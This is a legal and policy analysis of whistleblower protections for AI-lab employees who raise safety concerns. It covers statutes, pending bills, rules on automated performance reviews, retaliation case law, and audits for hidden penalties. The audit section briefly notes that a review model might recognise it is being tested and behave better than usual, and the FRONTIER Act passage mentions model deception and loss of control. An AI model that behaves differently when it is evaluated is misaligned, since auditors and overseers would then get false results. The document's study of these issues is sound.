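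Small differences in wording have decided many of these cases. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress closed that gap in 2010, which helps American staff of a subsidiary such as Google DeepMind. The Supreme Court later held that Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees of a listed company's contractors.

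The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is more generous, with double back pay for victims of retaliation and rewards for some tips. But it protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, so a memo to a manager is not enough.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a release that is legal in most of the United States could be a breach in Europe. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it. It therefore fits the researcher's finding better than section 1102.5 does, although both are tied to violations of law.

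The EU Whistleblower Directive protects contractors, volunteers, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees. They can report inside the company or to an authority, and the EU's AI Office has a channel for reports about AI. They may also go public if earlier reports brought no proper action or the danger is imminent. National laws set the penalties for retaliation.

The directive may be of little practical use to staff in California. The researcher could send the AI Office a report from San Francisco, but a European ban on retaliation may not apply to an American company's decision about an American employee.

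### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill (S.1792 in the Senate, H.R.3460 in the House) covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role, and protects two kinds of reports.

- An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI.
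- An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill sets no minimum number of casualties. According to Sayidali and colleagues, federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific" danger for decades, mainly in protections for government employees, and courts have not required a catastrophe. The researcher's finding would very likely qualify, and the explosives result might too.

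The bill's weak point is its wording about an appropriate response. Suppose the company answers her memo by adding a filter that blocks half of her test prompts, and then releases the model. Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, warn that an employer could present any response as appropriate, even a cosmetic one. They say she would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and they want Congress to delete the phrase.

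This may overstate her burden, because the bill also protects anyone who reasonably believes they are reporting a violation. She would need good reason to think the filter is inadequate, and her own test results could provide it. The phrase could do more harm to an employee who reports a danger on the day she finds it, because the company would not yet have failed to respond.

A report about weak security would not face this problem. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign spies at OpenAI is the kind of warning that the first category describes. But the bill would protect only reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or act. It would not protect someone for sending a document to outside researchers, journalists, or outside safety organisations.

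An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The ban on retaliation covers dismissal and discrimination "in any other manner" in the terms of employment, which seems broad enough to cover a lower performance rating that reduces a grant of shares.

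In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes every year. This was the proposal's best chance of a vote, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The amendment was still a proposal in August, and in September the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was still collecting signatures for the original bill. Neither version is known to have passed.

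### The Great American AI Act and its successor

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a much broader AI law in June 2026. Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) copies most of Grassley's protections, including the remedies, but defines an "AI violation" as only a breach of federal law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary* describes the term just as narrowly. On that reading, the draft would not protect the researcher.

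This is less certain because Section 113 also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under the whistleblower statute for federal employees, which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A court could conclude that the draft extends that protection to employees of private companies, or that they cannot make a disclosure under a statute written for government staff. If Congress means to cover dangers that don't involve breaking the law, it could remove the doubt by copying Grassley's wording.

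On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, without section 113. The bill was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let any member of the public confidentially report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, calls the omission of section 113 odd, because employees could use the reporting channel but "just can't keep their job afterward".

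That goes too far for California, where section 1102.5 would protect an employee who reported a breach of the new federal law. The researcher's more basic problem with the channel is that a test result showing that a model could help make a weapon is not a critical safety incident under the bill. The bill defines such an incident as unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, or certain kinds of deception by a model. It has a separate channel for reports of catastrophic risk, but only large developers can use it.

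The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53 among the laws the act targets. Retaliation against employees is not one of the three areas, so SB 53's whistleblower rules might survive even if much of the rest of the law were overridden. Those rules would have been less secure under the earlier draft, which barred any state law specifically regulating the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override several states' laws on developers.

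### How the regimes compare

The last column applies each regime to the researcher's finding, on the assumption that she uses one of the listed channels.

| Regime | Who is covered | Protected channels | Main remedy | Is the test result protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in California | Government; internal | Compensation through a lawsuit or state complaint | Only if she reasonably believes a law was broken |
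| SB 53 | Employees with safety roles at developers of the most capable models | State Attorney General; federal authorities; managers and certain colleagues | Lawsuit, legal fees, temporary court orders | Probably |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Staff of listed companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Federal agencies; Congress; internal | Reinstatement and compensation for losses | Only if it points to fraud on shareholders |
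| Dodd-Frank | People who report to the SEC | SEC | Reinstatement and double back pay | Only if it points to a securities violation |
| EU directive with the AI Act | Anyone who learns of a breach through work | Internal; authorities; the public, on conditions | Set by national law | Probably, if EU law applies to her job |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and independent contractors | Federal authorities; Congress; internal | Reinstatement and double back pay | Very likely, once the company has failed to respond properly |
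| Great American AI Act (draft) | Employees and independent contractors | Federal authorities; Congress; internal | Reinstatement and double back pay | Unclear |

### Contractors, outside testers and visa holders

Some of the people best able to find a dangerous fault do not work for the developer. SB 53's whistleblower rules leave out contractors, although an earlier draft included them. Grassley's bill covers independent contractors whom the developer pays, but Gitau and colleagues point out that it would not cover many outside evaluators. Suppose an independent organisation tests a model before release under an unpaid partnership, and one of its staff discovers that the developer has published only the flattering results. Because the developer is not her employer, she has no claim against it if it responds to her report by ending the organisation's access to its models.

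Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting anyone who has a written agreement with a developer for access to a non-public system. That would help invited testers, but not independent researchers who probe public models. Sayidali and colleagues want to protect these researchers too, but accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to end someone's access.

Employees whose visas the developer sponsors have a different problem, because the bill doesn't mention immigration status. Gitau and colleagues propose counting it as retaliation when a developer withdraws sponsorship after a protected report. The employee could then stay and work for up to two years, a period that could be renewed while the complaint is pending.

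### Unvested equity

None of the American statutes or bills above specifies whether "back pay" includes shares that would have vested if the employee had kept her job. Gitau and colleagues think Grassley's bill probably allows employees to recover them. But courts have often treated such losses as speculative, and one court recently held that stock options are not wages.

The difference could be large. Suppose an engineer earns $280,000 a year in salary and another $280,000 in vesting shares, close to the median reported at Anthropic, and wins her case two years after her dismissal. At the original share price, she has lost $1.12 million. If back pay covers only salary, the doubled award is also $1.12 million, so she breaks even. But if the shares have risen fivefold, she has lost $3.36 million and the award covers a third of it. Other damages might make up some of the rest, but she could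 not count on them when deciding whether to speak up.

Sayidali and colleagues note that courts may find equity especially hard to value when a company is private. That argument is weaker for Anthropic's staff now that the company is listed and its shares have a daily market price. It is still uncertain how long the employee would have stayed, and so how many shares would have vested. Naming equity in the bill would settle whether it counts. Sayidali and colleagues also want the bill to include a sentence making it unlawful retaliation to take back shares that an employee already owns.

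### Signing away a claim

Employees who have signed arbitration agreements like those at Meta cannot rely on Section 1102.5 to get their claims into court, because federal law generally enforces such agreements. Grassley's bill would let them go to court anyway. It also provides that no contract can waive its protections. Read literally, this would include a release that an employee signs on leaving in return for severance pay, although a court might still allow people to settle disputes that have already arisen.

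These clauses help employees only after they have spoken up. An employee who has signed a broad confidentiality agreement may not know that it is unenforceable, or may not want to spend two years proving it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that this is why broad agreements deter people from speaking up.

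SEC Rule 21F-17 makes it a violation to impose an agreement that impedes reports to the SEC, even if the agreement silences nobody. One company paid an $18 million penalty in a case under the rule. In 2024, lawyers for OpenAI staff invoked SEC rules against the company's exit agreements. But the rule protects communication with a markets regulator, and a warning about biological weapons would more naturally go elsewhere. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to write a similar rule into the AI bill.

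### Objections to broader protection

LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone with access to them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

LawAI would address this objection by controlling where the information goes. The government could set up an office or hotline experienced in handling sensitive material, and the law could protect only reports made through approved channels. This answers most of the objection in the researcher's case, because an official can assess the danger without anyone publishing her test prompts.

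Existing trade-secret immunity does not clearly cover such a report, however. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The researcher suspects a danger but no violation of law. Grassley's bill protects only "lawful" acts and contains no trade-secret immunity, so a company might argue that her report was unlawful because it contained trade secrets. Leaving out technical details would reduce this risk but make the report less useful. Congress could avoid the dispute by extending the immunity to confidential reports of substantial and specific dangers.

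Security concerns make it harder to justify protecting employees who go public. Gitau and colleagues would protect them when other channels have failed or are futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious, but not if they disclose classified information. They argue that public warnings are an alternative to heavier regulation. But an employee would often have to judge alone whether the danger was imminent, and unclassified test results can still help an attacker. A narrower rule could protect an employee who announces that the company released a model despite a failed weapons test, but not one who publishes the prompts that made the model fail.

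Employers might also worry that a broad standard would turn ordinary disagreements into legal claims, since almost anyone on a safety team could point to a recent memo after a bad review. The word "specific" should exclude a general complaint that the company is moving too fast, and the employee would still have to link the memo to the review. But many routine test reports could qualify, and a company could not safely assume that only formal complaints count. A company can prepare by keeping good evidence for every low rating, which may be harder if it lets AI draft its reviews.

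## Rules on automated staff decisions, and proving retaliation by score

Even if the law protects the researcher's memo, she has to connect it to her low rating. SB 947, which California's governor signed on September 30, 2026, restricts how employers use software to discipline or dismiss staff. Its main duties probably don't cover an ordinary rating, so she would have to rely mostly on older retaliation law. Under the statutes most likely to cover her, she would not have to prove that anyone wanted to punish her. But her claim could fail if the software processed her memo and no person read it.

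### The review that SB 947 requires

SB 947 takes effect on July 1, 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, called SB 947 the first such law in the United States.

Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

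The employee must receive a written notice along with the decision. The notice must include the fact that the employer relied primarily on such a system, confirmation that a person reviewed the result, and the name of someone she can contact. She can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used.

Suppose the company dismisses the researcher in August 2027 because a tool ranked her last for output. A personnel officer checks the count of 22 code changes against the company's records and finds it correct. This check may satisfy the law, which lets the officer corroborate a decision with the same data that produced the score. A June version of the bill would have required an independent investigation, according to the Assembly's privacy committee. The officer may also rely on a supervisor's evaluation, even if the supervisor is hostile or the same tool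 drafted it.

Her best argument would be that the count is "incomplete or misleading" because it leaves out six weeks of safety tests. An officer who accepted this could not use the score. But the law doesn't require the company to tell her about the score before deciding, so she may learn of it too late to mention the tests.

Much also depends on the word "primarily", which SB 947 does not define. A company could say that the score was one factor among several. The law partly addresses this. Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. That phrase omits termination, although the same sentence of the law ends by referring to a "disciplinary or termination decision". The omission looks like a drafting slip, but a company could argue that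 the burden of proof does not shift in dismissal cases.

Earlier versions of the bill let workers sue for damages, but its digests show that legislators removed this right. They also replaced the right to a copy of twelve months of data with a right to a description. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the enacted law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, less than two hours' pay for the median Anthropic engineer. The Commissioner or a prosecutor can also seek court orders and punitive damages, so a serious case could cost a company much more.

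### Ratings, assignments and access

SB 947 does not define a disciplinary decision either. The term would normally cover a formal warning, a suspension or a demotion. A middling annual rating that reduces an employee's share grant would be hard to describe as discipline, and moving someone to another project would be harder still.

The bill's history helps only a little in deciding this. The June version defined an "employment-related decision" to include performance evaluations and the assignment of work, and the enacted text omits this definition. But even in the June version, the duty to investigate applied only to discipline, dismissal and "deactivation", such as closing a driver's account. The broad definition supported a separate ban on predicting workers' behaviour, beliefs or intentions to make decisions about them. Legislators also dropped that ban, which probably hurts people who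 raise objections more than the loss of the definition does.

A rating could still come under the review duties indirectly. A low rating might put the researcher on a formal improvement plan that threatens dismissal, which is closer to discipline. Or the company might later dismiss everyone rated 2 or lower, and she could argue that this termination decision relied primarily on the software that had proposed the ratings months earlier. The Meta employees' suit over the 2026 layoffs raises a similar question about scores that influence a later decision.

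Two other prohibitions in SB 947 apply to any use of an automated decision system, including for ratings and assignments. An employer may not use such a system to violate employment law, or to "predict and take adverse action against" a worker for exercising legal rights. A manager who used a scoring tool to punish a worker for a protected memo would therefore break SB 947 as well as the whistleblower statute.

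The word "and" in the enacted wording may narrow the second prohibition. The committee described the June version as banning systems that predict "or" take adverse action. With "and", a company might not break the rule if it scored its teams on how likely they were to contact a regulator but did nothing with the scores. The rule also does not help an employee whose objection is not protected by law.

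Software that cuts off the researcher's access to unreleased models may be outside SB 947 altogether, because the law's definition excludes "identity and access management tools". The law also exempts systems that an employer reasonably needs in order to comply with federal defence contracts. That exemption might cover an insider-risk tool on a classified project, but it would not cover a developer's ordinary performance reviews just because the company has such a contract.

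### California's privacy and civil-rights rules

California's privacy regulations cover some of the decisions that SB 947 leaves out. Argento, Gordon and Ray explain in *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Create New Compliance Challenges* that, from January 1, 2027, the rules will apply to hiring, the assignment of work, pay, promotion, demotion and dismissal. They could therefore cover a rating that reduces a researcher's share grant, if the rating effectively sets the researcher's pay.

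The state privacy agency's regulations (CPPA, 2026) apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

A manager who accepts the proposed 2 without opening the spring's test reports arguably fails the second condition. The company would then have to notify the researcher before using the tool and, if she asked, explain the tool's logic, its output and how the company used it. If the manager read the reports and still chose a 2, the researcher would have none of these rights under the automated-decision rules. This gives companies a reason to make reviews more careful, but also to keep records that only make the reviews look careful.

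She could not count on opting out. Argento and colleagues note that an employer can refuse an opt-out for decisions on pay or assignments if the tool works as intended and does not discriminate. It can refuse one for promotions and dismissals if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer. A tool that undervalues safety work might pass the discrimination test, since objecting to a release is not a characteristic like race or sex.

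Older rights may be more useful to her. Under the same privacy law, employees can ask for the specific pieces of personal information a company has collected about them, even if a person made the decision. California's Labor Code also lets them inspect personnel records about their performance. These requests might reveal a score or draft that her manager never mentioned, although a company can withhold some material, such as legal advice.

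The state's civil-rights rules on automated decision systems took effect on October 1, 2025, as CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) notes. They prohibit discrimination based on protected characteristics, which do not include safety dissent. But they require employers to keep data from these systems for four years, so the evidence should still exist if the researcher sues.

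### Software that reads emotions

AB 1883, which the governor signed on the same day as SB 947, bans workplace surveillance tools that use AI to infer an employee's emotional state or collect data from the nervous system. It sets no start date, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027. The definition of a surveillance tool, quoted in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), includes systems that collect employees' communications, not only cameras and microphones.

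The ban could therefore cover software that grades the tone of Slack messages, or an insider-risk tool that looks for "disgruntled" staff. A performance summary that describes the researcher as "increasingly frustrated with the launch team" might also count as inferring her emotions, but one that says she "disagreed with the launch team eleven times" probably would not. A company could comply by changing the wording and still give her a lower rating for the same messages.

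An earlier version of the bill would have helped objectors more. The California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), which summarizes the May text, lists a ban on using surveillance tools to infer information about workers' legally protected activities. The enacted law has no such ban. Senate amendments also removed workers' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The penalty is up to $500 per violation.

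### European rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the rule at issue in the Dutch Uber cases, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When the law allows such a decision, the employee can generally demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result.

In December 2023, eight months after the Amsterdam court's narrower Uber judgments, the EU's Court of Justice broadened what counts as an automated decision. It held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made an automated decision by calculating a person's score if the bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA had argued that only the banks made decisions. If the same reasoning applies inside a company, a manager's signature would not exempt a score from Article 22 when the manager nearly always follows it. Google DeepMind's London staff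 come under separate British rules, which Parliament loosened in 2025.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, regulates tools whether or not a person makes the final decision. It classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to decide on promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate performance. Employers must assign competent people to oversee such systems, tell workers before using them and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. People seriously affected by a decision can ask what part the system played. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026 but are now expected in December 2027.

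The AI Act already bans most uses of AI to infer emotions at work. The European Commission reads this ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it generally would not cover analysis of typed messages. California's new law seems broader on that point.

| Rule | In force | Staff decisions covered | Does it apply if a manager decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947's review duties | July 2027 | Discipline and dismissal | Yes, if the employer relied primarily on the system |
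| SB 947's ban on violating employment law | July 2027 | Any | Yes |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | January 2027 | Hiring, assignment, pay, promotion, demotion, dismissal | Only if the manager's review fails the three conditions |
| AB 1883 | January 2027 | Any, if AI surveillance infers emotions | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | 2018 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Possibly, if the manager draws strongly on a score |
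| AI Act's employment duties | Expected December 2027 | Hiring, promotion, dismissal, some task allocation, performance evaluation | Yes |

None of these rules requires a company to give credit for safety work. A fully informed reviewer could comply with all of them and still give the researcher a 2 because she wrote less code.

### Whether the company knew about the memo

If the researcher sues in the United States for retaliation over a protected memo, the first dispute may be about who knew of it, since a manager cannot easily retaliate for a complaint they have never heard of. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected a retaliation claim partly because the employer had been considering the employee's transfer before it learned of her lawsuit. The Court held that going ahead with an existing plan was no evidence that the lawsuit had caused the transfer.

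If she sent the memo to the manager who rated her, it will usually be easy to prove that the manager knew about it. Proving knowledge is harder if she used an anonymous channel. Anonymity may stop a manager from retaliating, but if her rating falls anyway, she has to show that someone worked out who she was.

An employee may not need to show that her employer was certain she had reported something. The Labor Department's rules for Sarbanes-Oxley complaints cover an employer that "knew or suspected" that an employee had done so. California's section 1102.5 also covers an employer that "believes" an employee has disclosed information or may do so. If a leak-tracing tool named her as the probable source of a report to a regulator, and her manager saw the result, that could establish that the employer suspected her.

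### Whether a low rating is harmful enough

In *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), the Supreme Court held that retaliation under federal civil-rights law includes anything that might well dissuade a reasonable worker from complaining. Sheila White, a forklift operator at a railway yard, had complained of sexual harassment. Her employer moved her to harder and dirtier track work at the same pay, and later suspended her without pay for 37 days before reimbursing her. Under the Court's standard, trivial annoyances don't count, but exclusion from a training lunch might if it affected the employee's career.

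By this standard, a rating that cost the researcher $26,000 in bonus would very likely qualify, and losing access to unreleased models might too. A rating with no effect on her pay or prospects is a weaker basis for a claim, and many courts have held that a poor review alone is not enough. A company might also argue that a small loss would not deter someone with millions of dollars in shares. But the test is how a reasonable worker would react, and an employee who can afford the loss may still be deterred by damage to her career.

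California courts use a somewhat different test, which comes from *Yanowitz v. L'Oréal* (2005), a discrimination case that they have also applied to whistleblowers. Under this test, the treatment must materially affect the terms or conditions of the job, including prospects for promotion. Courts can consider a series of acts together, so the researcher could combine her removal from release testing in June, her exclusion from planning meetings and her rating in December, even if each seemed minor.

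*Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024) sets a lower standard for harm but may not apply. The St. Louis police moved Sergeant Jatonya Muldrow from an intelligence unit to a uniformed post at the same rank and pay, and she lost her FBI credentials, a take-home car and a regular schedule. The Supreme Court held that an employee alleging a discriminatory transfer must show only "some harm" to the terms of her employment, not significant harm. The Court expressly left the stricter test from *Burlington Northern* in place for retaliation claims under the same civil-rights law.

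The researcher's lawyer could still argue for the lower bar under Sarbanes-Oxley, which bans discrimination against whistleblowers "in the terms and conditions of employment". That wording resembles the provision in Muldrow's case. If the argument succeeded, moving her off release testing at full pay would almost certainly meet that bar, since she would lose access and interesting work much as Muldrow did. The reassignment might still meet the *Burlington Northern* test if the argument failed, but she would have to show that it would deter people from reporting.

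### Whether the memo contributed to the rating

Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, said that colleagues had pressed him to skew reports that were supposed to be independent. He told his supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review. The supervisor then recommended removing him, and UBS dismissed him. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower must show that his whistleblowing was a contributing factor in the employer's decision, but does not have to prove retaliatory intent.

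This matters for AI-drafted reviews because the manager may have no grudge. Suppose the researcher's manager likes her but gives her a 2 because the summary mentions "friction with the launch team". If the friction consisted of her protected warnings, they contributed to the rating, and the manager's goodwill would not defeat her claim. To prove that the friction was her warnings, she would need the messages the summary drew on, which is one reason to ask for her data early. She has only 180 days to file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint with the Labor Department.

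The researcher would still have to show that her memo actually contributed to the decision. In 2025 an appeals court threw out Murray's jury verdict for a second time because the trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. Showing that the memo could have influenced the tool would therefore not be enough.

California's Supreme Court adopted a similar approach to section 1102.5 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), a case that centred on a low score. Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG, which judged him by his sales and by scores from managers who watched him work. He said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson reported this twice to an anonymous ethics line and told his supervisor directly that he objected. The supervisor continued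 to oversee his evaluations. Lawson had missed sales targets and was already on an improvement plan, and PPG dismissed him for failing to meet its goals.

A lower court had required Lawson to show that PPG's explanation was a pretext, a false reason covering the real one. The state Supreme Court held that he did not have to. An employee with a poor record can still win if her report also contributed to the decision, so the researcher could admit that she made only 22 code changes. SB 53's whistleblower rules use the same test.

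A California law presumes retaliation if an employer acts against a whistleblower within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can rebut this. If she submitted the memo in May, the presumption could cover her June reassignment but not her December rating. She would have to show how the reassignment led to the rating.

### When a hostile manager's comments pass through the tool

Someone with no grudge may approve a rating that a hostile manager has influenced. Vincent Staub, a hospital technician and army reservist, had two supervisors who resented his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other later reported that he had violated it. A personnel executive who did not share their hostility reviewed his file and dismissed him. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor, motivated by bias, acts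 with the intent to cause the harm and that act is a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of it.

The executive's own judgement did not automatically break the connection between the supervisors' bias and the dismissal, and it would be odd if a software calculation did. Suppose the researcher's manager resents the memo and writes "obstructive" in the notes that the tool reads. The tool proposes a rating of 2, and a pay committee that has never met her accepts it. If the manager meant to lower her rating and the note contributed to the result, *Staub* supports holding the company responsible.

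The company would have a stronger defense if the committee had ignored the tool, read her work and given her a 2 for unrelated reasons. A review that relied on the manager's note would not help it much. *Staub* also left open whether a company is liable when a biased colleague, rather than a supervisor, supplies the information. That question could come up more often with tools that collect feedback from the whole team.

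*Staub* concerned a law protecting members of the armed forces, and courts have adapted its reasoning to other statutes. The researcher needs that reasoning less where *Murray* applies, because she would not have to prove the manager's hostility. But it still helps her answer a company that says the people who made the final decision knew nothing about her memo.

### The company's defence

Even if the researcher shows that the memo contributed to the decision, the company can still win under both Sarbanes-Oxley and California law by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without her report. Courts don't attach percentages to this standard, but a company that shows only a 60 percent chance that it would have given the same rating would meet the ordinary civil standard and probably fail this one.

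In *Murray* the Supreme Court said that the way to test causation is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The parties may disagree about what to change. Suppose the researcher spent five of her six weeks on tests the company had assigned and one on the memo. Removing only the memo would give her one more week of ordinary work, enough for about three more code changes and a total of 25. If the company gives a 2 to everyone with fewer than 30, she would have got a 2 anyway. Removing the tests as well would bring her total to 40.

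The company has the better argument if the law protects only the disclosure and the tests were ordinary work. It can value code more than tests, even foolishly, without that being illegal retaliation. Her lawyer would try to show that the tests and the report were a single protected activity, but the statutes mostly protect giving information, not finding it. Even a sympathetic claim could therefore fail if the low score comes entirely from time spent on the tests.

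She has a better chance if the company did not follow its own measure consistently. A colleague who made 22 changes because he spent six weeks interviewing candidates may still have received a 4. Or the manager may have ignored the code count until the memo arrived. Evidence like this makes it hard for the company to show that it would have given a 2 to an otherwise identical employee who had kept quiet.

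### When only the software read the memo

The hardest case is one where nobody who decides the score knows about the memo. Suppose the researcher sends her memo to a safety committee, and her manager never hears of it. In December the review tool finds the memo in the company's files, proposes a score of 2 and writes that she "resists launch priorities". The manager accepts the draft without asking where the phrase came from.

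On the usual approach, her claim is likely to fail, because the manager who gave the rating did not know about the memo, and the committee, which did know, played no part in the rating. *Staub* is hard to apply here because it concerned a supervisor who intended the harm, whereas a language model is not a supervisor and she could hardly prove that it intended anything.

One can reasonably argue that the data in the system should count as the company's knowledge. The company gave the tool access to the memo, asked it to judge her and adopted the result. If a human assistant had read the memo and recommended a 2 because of it, a court could treat the assistant's knowledge as relevant. A company should not escape liability by giving the assistant's job to software. The argument is strongest under *Murray*, because if the law does not require hostile intent, there is less reason to require that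 a particular person had the complaint in mind.

A company would answer that it stores millions of documents and does not know everything in them. If storing a complaint counted as knowing about it, every employee with a complaint on file could claim that her manager knew about it. The Labor Department's phrase "knew or suspected" also seems to describe a person's state of mind.

A narrower rule would avoid most of this difficulty. A court could count the system's data as knowledge only if the tool used the complaint to produce the score and the company relied on that score. Logs of the documents the tool retrieved would be good evidence that it had processed the memo, but not that the memo lowered the rating. The company could still show that the memo made no difference.

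*Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case in federal court in California, offers limited support. In 2024 the judge let a job applicant pursue the claim that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers that used its software to screen applications. But the alleged agent was the company, not the software, and the ruling did not concern whistleblowers.

EU law would require her to prove less at the outset. Under the Whistleblower Directive, if an employee shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, the harm is presumed to be retaliation. The employer then has to prove that it had justified grounds for its action. It might do so by showing that nobody knew about the report, but the employee would not first have to prove that someone did.

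None of these arguments would save her American claim if the tool had counted only code and never read the memo, because the memo would have played no part in the score, however unfairly the tool treated her safety work. American whistleblower law has no clear counterpart to the ban on indirect discrimination that helped Deliveroo's riders in Bologna.

The researcher can reduce the problem by emailing her manager before the rating is final, explaining the six weeks of tests and attaching the memo, so that the manager knows about both. The company might still cite *Breeden* and argue that it had already planned to give her a 2, so the email would help most if she sent it before the tool produced its first draft.

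## Testing for and preventing hidden penalties

A company can test whether a tool penalises people who object by giving it two versions of one employee's record, only one of which contains a safety objection, and comparing the ratings. It can also compare the real ratings of objectors with those of similar colleagues. The first test misses harm that happens outside the tool, and the second can miss even a large penalty if few people have objected. No AI developer is known to have published results from either test. Six companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, but the published terms do not require those auditors to review staff decisions.

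### Comparing two versions of one record

In a paired-record test, an auditor takes a realistic year of a researcher's messages, code and feedback and makes two copies. The researcher's memo argues for delaying the release in one copy, and is replaced in the other by a memo of the same length, about the same tests, that concludes the release can go ahead. Deleting the memo from one copy would be a worse test, because it would also remove evidence of her skill. The auditor runs both copies through the whole tool, including the search that picks which documents the model reads, and repeats the test with many other records.

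This test works even where hardly anyone has objected, because the auditor writes the pairs. Suppose the tool scores employees out of ten, its scores for the same file vary between runs with a standard deviation of half a point, and an objection lowers the score by 0.2 points. About 80 pairs would give the auditor an 80 percent chance of detecting the penalty.

But the test measures only how the tool treats a finished record. Both copies contain the same low code count, so to show how safety work affected that count, the auditor would need a third copy that replaces the safety work with ordinary work. Rewriting the record won't expose a manager who took the researcher off release testing in June, unless the auditor also invents the work she would otherwise have done that autumn. A test with standard instructions also won't show how the tool behaves when a hostile manager writes the instructions.

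A model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The auditor can make this less likely by using realistic records and submitting them during the ordinary review season. Real records would be the most convincing, but employees may not want an auditor reading a year of their messages. The company would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

### Comparing objectors with their colleagues

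An outcome audit examines what happened to real people, whatever the cause. It detects harm from lost output, worse assignments and hostile managers as well as from a biased model. Its weakness is a small sample, because few employees object in any one year.

Suppose that 15 people objected to releases last year, and that 10 percent of their colleagues were rated in the company's bottom tenth. Suppose also that each objector's true risk of such a rating was 24 percent. That figure is invented, but it is about what would result if a tool lowered each objector's score by slightly less than 0.6 standard deviations. On average, 3.6 of the 15 objectors would get a bottom rating, compared with 1.5 if there were no penalty.

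An auditor would normally call this a penalty only if chance alone would produce the result less than 5 percent of the time. Four or more low ratings would occur by chance 5.6 percent of the time, so the auditor needs at least five. Even if the penalty exists, five or more will occur only about 28 percent of the time.

| Objectors | Low ratings expected with no penalty | Low ratings needed | Chance of detecting the penalty |
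|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.5 | 5 | 28% |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 79% |
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 98% |

A company whose 15 objectors received four bottom ratings could therefore truthfully report finding no statistically significant difference. Readers need to know the number of objectors to interpret such a statement.

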